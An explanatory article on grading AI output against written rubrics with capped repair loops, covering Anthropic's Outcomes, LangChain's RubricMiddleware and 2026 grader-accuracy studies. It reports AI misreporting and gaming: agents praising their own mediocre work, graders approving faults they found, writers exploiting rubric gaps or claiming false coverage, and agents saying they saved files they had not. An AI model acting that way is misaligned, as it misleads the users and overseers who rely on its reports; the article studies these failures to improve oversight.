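# Grading AI output against a written rubric with a capped number of repairs: when to trust the AI grader

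## What rubric grading with capped repair is

Rubric grading with capped repair is a method for checking and improving AI output. One language model produces the work, and another scores it against a written list of requirements and lists its faults. The first model then revises the work. The cycle repeats until the work meets every requirement or reaches a preset limit on attempts. Developers use the method for documents, spreadsheets and code, usually so that a person does not have to read every draft.

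A typical case comes from *Define outcomes*, the documentation for one commercial version of the method, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A user asks an agent, a language model that can use tools and carry out a long task by itself, to value the retailer Costco in an Excel workbook. The agent has to use the discounted cash flow method, which forecasts a company's future cash and converts it into today's money. The user also supplies twelve requirements. Some concern the finance, such as five years of historical revenue, projections at least five years ahead, and a long-run growth rate no higher than that of the whole economy. Others concern the file, such as clearly labelled sheets and an analysis of how the valuation changes with the discount rate and the growth rate. When the agent finishes, a second model checks the workbook against the requirements. If that analysis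 is missing, the second model reports the gap, the agent adds the missing table, and the second model checks the workbook against all twelve requirements again.

The list is a *rubric*, and each of its twelve lines is a *criterion*. The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They ask that a rubric's criteria be explicit, organised, separable from one another and open to independent checking. The model that builds the workbook is the *writer*, even when it writes code, and the workbook is the *artifact*. The model that applies the rubric is the *grader*, which research papers mostly call the judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses "grader" for test code and human reviewers, but here the word always means a language model.

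A *verdict* is the grader's decision on one criterion or on the whole artifact. In a repair loop, the artifact fails if any criterion is unmet. A *repair round* is a revision followed by a new grading, and the *cap* is the limit on the number of gradings or repair rounds.

### Comparing, scoring and checking

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges of other models' answers. The judgments of GPT-4, the strongest model tested, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

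That headline result is about preference between answers, and comparison remains one of the main ways to grade. The grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits ranking, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates (20 candidates make 190 pairs). Comparison is a poor way to decide when to stop repairs, because the better of two Costco workbooks may still be wrong.

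A grader can instead give a single answer an overall score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt for a single score from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A developer can at least set a threshold on such a score, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss subtle differences between answers and are likely to shift when the grading model changes. Unless the grader adds an explanation, the writer also has to guess what is wrong. A workbook that scores 6 might lack a sheet or rest on an absurd growth forecast.

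Judging each criterion separately gets around this. Chen and colleagues distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality one by one, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Repair loops tend to use yes-or-no verdicts because the writer can treat the failed criteria as a list of things to fix, and the software can stop when all criteria are met. Yes-or-no questions can still require judgement. One line of the Costco rubric requires growth assumptions to be both explicitly stated and reasonable. Anyone can check that the workbook states them, but two analysts could disagree about whether they are reasonable.

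Any of these approaches can also give the grader a *reference answer*, a known correct answer to compare with the work. This helps most with factual and mathematical questions, where the grader may not reliably produce the correct answer itself. A Costco valuation has no single correct figure, so the grader has to rely almost entirely on the rubric.

### The loop in Anthropic's Outcomes

Anthropic's version, called Outcomes, is part of Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on the company's own infrastructure. Outcomes entered public beta in May 2026 (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). It is a convenient example because the whole loop, including the cap, is built in.

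A run begins when the user sends a description of the work and a rubric. According to *Outcomes*, a worked guide to the feature (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), the description specifies what the writer should make, and the rubric specifies how the grader should check it. The grader takes the rubric as free text, so the user can write it as prose or a formatted list. The writer starts at once, works with whatever tools the user has given it, and saves its files to an output folder.

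The platform then starts a grader in its own context window, which is the text available to a model when it produces an answer. The grader therefore has the rubric and the artifact but not the writer's reasoning. According to Nowicki and Bhat, the grader runs on the same model as the writer and has the same tools. It can open the workbook or trace a formula as well as the writer can, so the two differ mainly in the information they have.

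The grader is separate from the writer because agents overrate their own work. A March 2026 engineering post from Anthropic describes agents confidently praising output that a human would find plainly mediocre, especially in matters of taste such as visual design. Moving the grading to another agent did not remove the leniency, but tuning a separate grader to be sceptical was far easier than making a writer critical of its own output.

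The grader returns a verdict on each criterion and an explanation. If any criterion fails, the explanation goes to the writer, which revises the artifact. A new grader then checks the whole revision. Because it has no memory of the previous verdicts, it can fail a criterion that passed a round earlier, even if the writer has not changed that part of the work. In Nowicki and Bhat's published run, on the economics of charging stations, the artifact passed on the third grading.

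The user also sees the explanation, but not the reasoning behind it. While the grader works, the platform sends only a periodic signal that grading is still in progress.

By default the cap is 3, and the user can raise it to 20. The Costco example sets it at 5. Each grading ends with a result code, and an interruption by the user produces one as well:

| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
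| `satisfied` | The grader found every criterion met | The session goes idle |
| `needs_revision` | At least one criterion is unmet and attempts remain | The writer starts a repair |
| `max_iterations_reached` | Criteria remain unmet at the cap | The writer takes one closing turn, with no further grading, and the session goes idle |
| `failed` | The rubric does not apply to the work | The session goes idle |
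| `interrupted` | The user stopped the run | Work on this task pauses, and the user can set a new one |

The code `failed` means that the grader could not sensibly apply the rubric, for instance because the description called for an answer in the chat while the rubric required the grader to inspect a file. It does not mean that the work is bad. An idle session means only that the agent has stopped. The session ends up idle whether the workbook passed or ran out of attempts, so the program has to read the result code to find out which happened.

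Anthropic now describes the agent's closing turn after the cap as an acknowledgement. In a mid-2026 Japanese edition of the same page, Anthropic's *アウトカムを定義する*, the agent might make one last revision before the session went idle. In both editions, no grading follows. So if the agent changes the file in that turn, the user downloads an ungraded version, and the grader's last explanation describes an older one. A developer could check for this by saving a copy of the artifact at each grading.

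### LangChain's version

LangChain, which makes open-source software for building agents, released a component with the same design as Anthropic's in June 2026, also in beta. It is called RubricMiddleware. In *Introducing Rubrics*, Seshadri and Runkle (2026) compare it to the `/goal` command in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In their example, the writer has to produce a Python function that finds repeated items in a list. The grader runs a set of tests and reports that one fails because the function crashes when the list contains other lists. The writer fixes the crash, and the function passes the second grading.

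LangChain's *Grading rubrics* gives the same default cap of 3 and the same first four result codes, but it has `grader_error` instead of `interrupted`, for when the grader itself fails, such as when the model provider times out. More importantly, LangChain's grader reads the transcript of the writer's work, which Anthropic's design deliberately withholds. It has tools only if the developer supplies them, and otherwise must reason from the transcript alone. The developer also chooses the grading model, which is often smaller and cheaper than the writer.

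When the cap ends a run, the software returns the writer's last output unchanged. LangChain's *RubricMiddleware* technical reference tells developers to check a separate status field if their program needs to detect work that never passed. Developers can easily get this wrong because the output includes no warning and the final grading record still reads `needs_revision`, as in earlier rounds.

A cap of 3 can mean two repairs or three. In LangChain's documentation, the cap is the number of gradings, so 3 allows two repairs between them. The launch post describes the same setting as the number of fix-and-regrade loops, which would allow three repairs. Anthropic defines its own cap as a number of "evaluate-then-revise cycles", which is also ambiguous. A developer who needs the exact figure can give the loop a criterion that no artifact could meet and count the gradings and repairs.

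### False passes and false fails

A grader can misjudge a criterion in two ways. A *false pass* is marking an unmet criterion as met, and a *false fail* is marking a met criterion as unmet.

Suppose the Costco workbook assumes that the company's cash will grow faster than the economy forever, and the grader misses it. If every other criterion passes, the loop reports `satisfied` and stops, and the user receives a bad valuation with a note saying it passed. If the assumption is fine but the grader misreads the cell, the workbook goes back for an unnecessary repair. That takes time and money, but the next grading may correct the mistake. For this reason, Nowicki and Bhat conclude that a grader should require concrete evidence before it passes anything.

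This is right as a default, but a false pass ends the loop only when nothing else fails in the same grading. If the workbook goes back because it failed another criterion, a fresh grader will look at the missed fault again. A false fail can do more than waste a round. The writer may damage sound work while trying to fix a nonexistent fault, and a false fail at the last permitted grading leaves a good artifact labelled as never having passed.

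False fails also add up over a long rubric. Take a grader that wrongly fails a met criterion only 3% of the time, and assume that its mistakes on different criteria are independent. A flawless workbook gets through all twelve criteria with probability 0.97¹², or about 69%. Nearly a third of perfect workbooks would go back for repair after the first grading. (The 3% is invented for the sake of the arithmetic, and real mistakes are probably not independent.)

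False passes happen in practice. In early runs of the system that Anthropic described in March 2026, the grader found real faults in software, then concluded that they were minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer who built the system spent several rounds reading the grader's logs and rewriting its instructions before its grading seemed reasonable, and even then it missed some bugs in deeply nested features.

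Neither term covers a criterion that is itself wrong, and LangChain's coding example appears to contain one. The user asks for the repeated items in the order in which they first appear. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, the natural reading gives 1 and then 2, but the test in LangChain's documentation requires 2 and then 1, the order in which the items are first repeated. A grader that fails the natural solution has applied its rubric correctly, because the rubric requires every test to pass. The loop would still push the writer away from what the user asked for, and a more accurate grader would make this happen more reliably.

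### What people use verdicts for

How much a wrong verdict matters depends on how the verdict is used. One use is scoring a benchmark. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a test of medical conversation. The scoring can be very simple. One metric in Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* scores a response by the share of rubric items it passes. If wrong verdicts fall evenly on the models being compared, a benchmark can tolerate a fair number of them, because the scores shift but the ranking mostly stays the same. A grader that favours one model makes the ranking unreliable.

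Rubric verdicts can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a developer adjusts a model so that outputs that earn a high reward become more likely. They can do this for open-ended tasks, where no program can check whether an answer is correct. If the grader repeatedly passes the same fault, training rewards that fault and the model learns to produce more of it.

The repair loop uses the verdict to decide whether to release the work. Spiral, a writing agent from the company Every, scores each draft against a rubric of editorial principles and the user's own voice and, according to Anthropic, returns only the drafts that pass. Other software can automate the same decision. In Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.hooks.anthropic*, which connects that job scheduler to Anthropic's service, `failed`, `max_iterations_reached` and `interrupted` all count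 as unsuccessful. The user receives one workbook based on one final grading, so errors cannot average out, and a grader that is right about most workbooks may still be wrong about this one.

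## Writing criteria that a grader can check

In Anthropic's Outcomes, users can make the grading stricter only by changing the rubric. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader tends to approve everything unless the rubric's wording forces it to look. In their example, the grader must check that a report on car-charging stations covers demand charges, the fees that a power company bases on a customer's peak use. The grader can pass a paragraph on the subject without looking at any source. If it must instead confirm that the section gives a figure in dollars per kilowatt, or as a share of operating costs, it has to find the figure.

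### From a goal to a list of criteria

The work starts with splitting the goal into single requirements. One line of Anthropic's Costco rubric needs this, because it requires growth assumptions to be both stated and reasonable. A grader can see that the assumptions are there, treat that as most of the job, and pass the whole line. Anthropic itself warns that vague criteria make for noisy grading. Here is one way to rewrite the line:

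| Requirement | What the grader must show |
|---|---|
| The "Assumptions" sheet gives a revenue growth rate for every projected year | The cell that holds each rate |
| The revenue projections use those rates | The formula in each projected year's revenue cell |
| Each rate lies within the range of Costco's past growth in the workbook, or a note beside it gives a reason and a source | The past growth rates, and the note for any rate outside their range |

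The last row replaces "reasonable" with a narrower test, so two graders should reach the same verdict and the user knows what a pass means. A growth rate within the historical range can still be wrong, for example because Costco is running out of places to build stores. Anthropic's rubric already applies this kind of test to profit margins, which must match historical trends unless the workbook justifies the difference. Each criterion added by splitting is another chance of a false fail.

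For each criterion, the rubric should also name the evidence that the grader must produce before it passes the work, such as a page it has fetched, a formula it has traced or a line number in a file. Nowicki and Bhat advise against prescribing an exact command, because if the command is unavailable, the check never runs and nobody notices. Their own rubric does name a tool for fetching pages, but this is safe only because the grader is sure to have it. They also advise anticipating the writer's shortcuts. For example, their rubric forbids the grader to accept a copy of a web page in place of the cited one. Without that rule, the writer could replace a dead link with a link to a site that republishes other people's text, and the grader would pass it.

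The rubric should include the correct answer wherever one exists, as it does for parts of even the Costco valuation. Costco publishes its revenue, so the user can put the last five years' figures in the rubric, and the grader does not have to look them up or rely on its memory.

The user then chooses between met/not-met verdicts and graded levels. For a repair loop, met/not-met is the better default. Levels are useful when partial success is worth recording, for instance to compare drafts. Each level needs its own description, because a grader given only the numbers 1 to 5 must invent the difference between a 3 and a 4. The user also has to decide which level counts as a pass.

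Weights matter only if the loop stops at a total score. With a threshold of 90 points out of 100, a workbook with an absurd growth assumption can still pass if the criterion it fails is worth 10 points. Essential criteria should therefore be mandatory, whatever the total score. A penalty such as "the report cites a source that does not exist" is met when the fault is present, so a loop that requires every criterion to be met would require the fault. Rewording it as "every source that the report cites exists" avoids this.

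Last, the rubric should list what the grader should ignore. Otherwise, according to Nowicki and Bhat, graders get distracted by style, faults that predate the writer's work, and extras nobody requested. They also suggest a set format for feedback, with a one-line score followed by a line for each failure that states what is wrong and what to do about it.

### The charging-station run

Nowicki and Bhat published a complete run, which shows what these choices do in practice. The task was a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars in the United States. It listed seven topics:

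- the range of installation costs
- demand charges
- how busy a station must be to break even
- subsidy programmes
- the finances of a named operator
- a sceptical source
- the split between hardware and installation costs

The writer could cite at most six sources, each with a word-for-word quotation of up to 25 words.

The writer received this list of topics, and the grader received a much more specific rubric. The rubric set a minimum for each topic and three checks for each citation: the page must load, the quotation must appear on it exactly, and the quotation must support the claim. The cap was 5 repairs.

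The first draft met the rubric on five topics. It called demand charges the largest "operational wildcard" in the business but didn't give the number the rubric required. For the named operator, it gave EVgo's net loss for the first quarter of 2024 and cited a news site. The rubric required a figure from a 10-K or a 10-Q, the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a citation to the filing itself. All six citations passed their checks.

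The writer added a demand charge of $20 per kilowatt and replaced the quarterly loss with EVgo's loss for the whole of 2024, $126.7 million. This time it cited a document on the SEC's website. The document was an earnings press release that EVgo had attached to a different form, the 8-K, and the second grader rejected it because the rubric included the words "not a press release." Nowicki and Bhat call this the rejection to study because the press release would have passed a rubric that required only an SEC web address.

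For the third grading, the writer cited the statement of operations from EVgo's 10-K. The grader found all seven topics covered and all six citations sound, and the loop returned `satisfied` just under 13 minutes after it began.

The run is good evidence that specific wording produces specific rejections. It is weaker evidence that the loop catches carelessness, because the writer had not seen the requirements it failed. In the explanation printed in the guide, the first grader mentioned that the rubric required an SEC filing from sec.gov, but not that it had to be a 10-K or 10-Q. The press release met the requirement the grader mentioned, so the second repair may have been necessary only because the first explanation was incomplete. The guide omits the standard text that the platform wraps around each explanation, so the writer may have had slightly more information. The graders also ignored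 the rubric's feedback format, which was a score line and one-sentence bullets. The printed explanations are solid paragraphs.

### Two false passes in the final verdict

The criterion for the named operator requires the net profit or loss from the company's most recent 10-K or 10-Q. The run started at 01:10 UTC on 6 May 2026, according to its log, which was still the evening of 5 May in the United States. The brief cites 2024 accounts from a filing that EVgo dates to 6 March 2025 in a later list of exhibits.

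By the time of the run, that was no longer the latest report of either kind. EVgo's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), which covers 2025, has a filing date of 9 March 2026. EVgo's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the first quarter of that year, bears signatures from 5 May, so it probably appeared only hours before the run. It might be harsh to expect a grader to find a filing that new. But the 10-K had been public for eight weeks, so the grader should have failed the criterion. (The guide carries a publication date of 3 May, which does not fit the log, but the 10-K was public by then too.)

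The old figure was accurate for 2024. EVgo (2026) reported a net loss of $126.7 million for that year and $95.4 million for 2025. The brief, which was about whether charging stations make money, therefore gave its readers a loss about a third larger than the latest annual one.

The quotation cited for EVgo's loss is a table heading that gives the title of the accounts, the currency and the dates of the two years covered, but no loss figure. The rubric required the quoted passage to back the claim, so this was also a false pass. The fault is minor because the cited page is the right place to look for the number.

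None of the three printed explanations mentions the age of the accounts, although the first draft used figures that were two years old. The second grader restated the criterion as requiring figures "from a 10-K or 10-Q", leaving out "most recent". Nowicki and Bhat leave out the same words when they summarise the criterion in their advice on rubrics.

The wording probably contributed. The criterion covers the type of figure, the operator, the age of the report and the type of source in one sentence. It gives three examples of unacceptable sources, and the graders enforced the source requirement well. But it doesn't require proof that the report is the latest. A grader may also not have today's date, or may treat the newest report in its training data as the latest, though the log does not show whether that happened here. A separate criterion would help: "The SEC's list of the operator's filings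 shows no later 10-K or 10-Q as of 5 May 2026. Give the date of the newest one."

The citation checks test whether each quotation supports its claim, but not whether every claim has a quotation to support it. None of the six quotations contains the $20 demand charge or the 20% utilisation at which a station breaks even. The first grader happened to find the $20 figure in a footnote to one of the sources, but the rubric did not require it to check.

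### What an official answer adds

The charging-station rubric had no official answer to draw on. Most of the exam questions that Lin (2026) studied in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* do have one, and Lin measured how much the official answer and the detailed criteria each contribute to grading.

Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in eight subjects, from physics to Chinese. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered them at three settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. To the resulting six answer sheets, Lin added two anchors, an empty sheet that should score zero and a sheet of official answers that should score close to full marks. Each of the six combinations of model and effort then graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 verdicts in total.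 The empty sheet scored zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

To measure how far the graders agreed, Lin used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

> intraclass correlation = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between graders + remaining variance)

The remaining variance includes cases where a grader is harsh on one particular answer. A result of 1 means it makes no difference who grades, and 0 means the score depends entirely on the grader and on chance. Lin used a version that requires graders to give the same score, not just the same ranking. Suppose one grader gives three answers 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They rank the answers identically, but the correlation is only 0.67 because the second grader is consistently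 stricter.

The correlation between graders can be low even when they disagree no more than usual. On six questions for which the examiners had published no scoring criteria, it was only 0.466, yet the graders' marks differed no more than on questions with detailed criteria. The correlation was low because the graders gave all six writers nearly the same marks, which left little variance between answers.

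That comparison involved different questions, so Lin also removed parts of the rubric from the same twelve questions and had the same answers regraded. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answers but no detailed criteria, so removing the criteria made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answers as well, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks. Grading remained good on questions that a grader could solve for itself, such as one in mathematics. On questions that it could only check against the official answer, the spread between the writers' marks shrank to about a third.

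Detailed criteria may still be useful. Three of the twelve questions were essays with no official answer, and Lin's comparison of spreads with and without the criteria rests on only five questions. The result applies mainly to exam answers with a known solution. In a brief on charging stations, a criterion such as "a figure in dollars per kilowatt" probably serves some of the same purpose as an official answer, because it gives the grader something definite to compare with the text when it would otherwise have to rely on its own judgment.

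Lin also tried more expensive graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and they did no better. The two most expensive combinations had a correlation of 0.813, compared with 0.913 for the two cheapest. With so few questions, that difference may well be noise, but it gives no reason to pay more. Greater reasoning effort brought a grader noticeably closer to the full-rubric scores only when the official answers were removed. The saving depends on an expensive first step, in which Lin used GPT-5.6 Sol to extract the questions and rubrics from the exam papers.

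The study shows consistency much more than correctness, because no person marked any of the answers and all six graders could agree on a wrong mark. The anchors, an empty page and an official answer, rule out the crudest failures but are about the easiest things to grade. A repair loop mostly has to separate nearly right work from right work, and Lin acknowledges that the study contains few comparisons between two good answers.

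### Letting a model write the rubric

Lin's rubrics came from material published by human examiners. Inventing a rubric is harder for a model. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder, using 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone.

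Experts wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria. Each covered a single requirement, and some covered needs that the request left unstated. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, should include rest breaks even if nobody asks for them. The researchers then had models pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric of their own, or with the experts' rubric. These are some of the results, as the percentage of correct choices:

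| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Without a rubric, several graders scored below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the pairs were chosen to mislead them. For all seven models in this comparison, switching from the model's own rubric to the experts' raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points.

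Most of the problem lay in the rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, people chose correctly 92% of the time with expert rubrics but only 61% of the time with rubrics that Gemini had written. Having a model refine its rubric made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two expert criteria per request, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

The five rubric-writing methods that the researchers examined recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the experts' lists. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too strong, since a criterion can be sensible even if the experts left it out. Some were clearly harmful, though. One user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into the query language of the database system MongoDB. The experts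 considered this unrealistic, and their rubric rewarded an answer that said so and handled a limited set of queries. The model's rubric required complete coverage and particular libraries the user had not requested, and it led the grader to prefer an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. In a repair loop, the same rubric would push an honest writer towards making that claim.

These experiments tested choices between two answers, but a grader in a repair loop has to judge one artifact at a time. The models tested are also older than the best ones available in December 2026, which may write better rubrics. However, the gap was 26.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 22.1 for the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro, so using a better model removed only a small part of it.

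For users who have no rubric, Anthropic suggests giving Claude a good example of the finished work, asking what makes it good, and turning the analysis into criteria. Anthropic gives no figures for how well this works, but *RubricBench* offers some indirect support. In its tests, the method that recovered the most expert criteria started from broad criteria chosen by people. A person should still read the draft rubric to add missing requirements and remove accidental features of the example. For instance, a new workbook should not fail for having eight sheets just because the example workbook has nine.

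A grader can make mistakes even with a good rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the grader noted that an answer lacked the complete code the expert rubric required, then preferred it anyway because it explained the problem better. A loop can prevent this kind of trade-off by having software, rather than the grader, check that every criterion has passed, but it still depends on the grader judging each criterion correctly.

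### Work that passes and is still poor

Anthropic's documentation contrasts the vague criterion "The data looks good" with a better one that requires a price column with numeric values. The better one is easy to check, but a column of zeros would meet it. Making a criterion checkable often means replacing what the user wants with a sign of it, so output can meet the criterion without giving the user what they want.

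The charging-station rubric has several criteria like this. One requires the brief to name a public funding programme. The brief named two, including the federal Section 30C tax credit. By then, as EVgo told its investors, a new law had addressed the termination of that credit. A brief could present the credit as a lasting source of income and still meet the criterion. No criterion requires a conclusion drawn from the seven topics, so seven accurate paragraphs would pass even if the reader couldn't tell from them whether a station is likely to make money.

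One way to find such gaps is to imagine the worst artifact that would meet every criterion, then add whatever requirement would rule it out. This catches the obvious gaps but works less well for qualities such as insight or good prose, which are hard to break into yes-or-no questions without losing most of what matters. Zhang and colleagues accept this limitation for creative writing. Graded levels may not solve the problem either. One essay question in Lin's study had a 26-level scale, yet the six writers' essay scores differed by at most 4% of full marks. The essays may have been equally good, but we can't tell without human markers.

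## Choosing and running the grader

After writing the rubric, the developer must decide which checks to run in ordinary code, which model should grade the rest, what to show that model, how many criteria it should judge at once, how strict its instructions should be, and how many times to run it. Researchers tested most of these choices in 2026, and some matter far more than others.

### What to leave to ordinary code

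Some criteria don't need an AI grader. A short program can check that a file exists, that a brief cites at most six sources, or that a quotation appears word for word on the cited page. It gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run.

Language models can be bad at such jobs. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 invented chatbot conversations, with length as one of the criteria. The model caught 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. Whether a reply is too long for its question is partly a matter of judgement, whereas a 500-word limit can be checked by counting words.

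Graders also struggle to follow a number through a workbook. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four graders on spreadsheets and slides from investment-banking tasks. On criteria that required tracing a value between sheets or files, even the best grader was wrong 14% of the time. Code can compare two cells perfectly if it is told which ones, but a writer that designs its own workbook may put them anywhere. The task description can solve this by fixing the names of important cells. If the Costco workbook must have a cell named `terminal_growth`, one line of code can check that the rate is below the limit in the rubric.

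Code can't check whether a quotation supports a claim or whether the reason given for an assumption is good. Criteria that combine checks code can do with checks that need judgement are worth splitting, so that the grader handles only the second kind. A developer who controls the whole loop can run the code checks first and let the writer fix any failures before any grading counts towards the cap. Code can still enforce a mistaken requirement, as LangChain's test for repeated items did.

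### How well models judge single criteria

For the criteria that do need judgement, the main evidence comes from RuVerBench, a test that Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* It contains 2,458 criteria, each with a human verdict. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other 843 concern records of coding agents' work, which average 49,400 tokens and include the commands each agent ran and their output. The grader reads the whole report or record and decides whether it meets one criterion.

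Two groups of people labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers then rechecked the evidence wherever the groups disagreed. They had already removed criteria that were subjective, joined several conditions or depended on missing information, so the rubrics are cleaner than those most users would write.

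The writers met 83% of the coding criteria, so a grader that passed everything would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use *balanced accuracy*, which averages a grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. A grader that passes everything scores 50. These are some of the results:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
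| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Human labellers (average) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best model in each column is about as accurate as the people. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the final labels came from their own answers and any mistake that both groups made counts as correct. The human average for coding combines a score of 94.8 for the hired labellers with 86.2 for the researchers' internal group, and GPT-5.4 scored between them.

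A score of 89.4 is still low for a repair loop. If the grader is wrong equally often on met and unmet criteria, a flawless twelve-criterion workbook has about a 26% chance of passing in one grading, down from the 69% calculated earlier. Mistakes that cluster on a few hard criteria would raise that chance, but a developer should still expect unnecessary repairs.

Peng and colleagues read the leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main types of error. In *partial satisfaction*, the grader passes a whole criterion because the answer meets part of it. For example, one criterion required a table row to give a study's title, a statistical test and a finding on industry diversification, and the grader passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. In *requirement expansion*, the grader adds a condition of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's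 filters for copied public code because it didn't explicitly call them a necessary safeguard. Splitting criteria should reduce partial satisfaction, and stating what is enough to pass should reduce requirement expansion.

The leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Strictness also varied with the type of work. GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements when grading coding records, but it often accepted near-matches on research reports.

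### Which model to use

Lin found that cheap graders did as well as expensive ones on exam answers. In RuVerBench, this partly held for research reports, where the small Qwen3.5-9B came within 4 points of GPT-5.4, but on coding records the smaller model was 18 points behind.

The likely reason is that the grader has to do different work in the two tasks. Lin's exam answers were mostly short, and the grader had the official answer for most questions, so it mainly had to compare two pieces of text. In a coding record, the grader first has to find the evidence without an official answer to guide it. That evidence may lie in several commands far apart, and the grader also has to notice when a later step undid an earlier one.

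The studies also differ in ways that exaggerate the contrast. Lin's cheapest graders were fairly capable recent models, while RuVerBench includes much weaker ones. Lin measured whether graders agreed with each other, and RuVerBench measured whether they agreed with people.

RuVerBench's models date from the spring of 2026. Dücker and colleagues published results for some later ones in November. Their test has 2,464 criteria from 24 banking tasks, with labels from practising bankers who agreed with each other 92.1% of the time (kappa 0.82). They report F1, which combines the share of real faults that a grader catches with the share of its reported faults that are real. A perfect grader scores 1, and a grader that passes everything scores 0. All the models below ran inside Gandalf, the team's own grading software:

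| Model | F1 | Cost of grading all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.895 | $48.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | $9.81 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | $19.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.719 | $6.16 |

GPT-6.1-Sol is newer than GPT-5.4 but scored lower than both it and GPT-5.4-Mini. The gaps between the top models are small enough to be noise, particularly as Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the set only once. GPT-5.4-Mini looks like the best value here, at less than a third of the price of the two models that scored higher. The cheapest model was clearly worse.

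A ranking of AI graders on one task may not hold on another. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had 17 models with publicly downloadable weights grade two university computing exams. A model's accuracy on one exam did not predict its accuracy on the other (rank correlation −0.07). Published rankings are useful for shortlisting models, but the final choice requires a trial on the developer's own kind of work.

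### What the grader may see

Anthropic withholds the transcript of the writer's work from its grader, while LangChain provides it. The better choice depends on where the evidence for a criterion is.

Dücker and colleagues compared three graders, all using Gemini 3 Flash, that differ in what they can inspect. Gandalf opens the files in their original format and can run code on them. Archipelago reads text extracted from the changed files, and Autorubric reads only the record of the writer's actions. On the banking tasks, their error rates were close, at 9.2%, 10.3% and 11.1%. On personal-assistant tasks, where a criterion might be that the agent sent a message or booked an appointment, Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of criteria, Autorubric on 7.6% and Archipelago on 21.8%, probably because it is hard to tell from extracted text what the agent did with its tools.

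*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a grader called Sauron that can search both the final state of the files and accounts and the record of actions. On 2,586 criteria from personal-assistant tasks, all graded with GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, which saw only the final state. Each team's grader came first on the team's own test, so small leads like this one deserve some scepticism.

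A second experiment showed much larger differences. Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of cases, each with one clean version and one containing a planted fault, such as a fabricated claim or a file that the agent said it had saved but hadn't. These are the shares that each grader flagged:

| Grader | Faulty versions flagged | Clean versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, final state only | 52% | 43% |
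| Gandalf with the record of actions | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |

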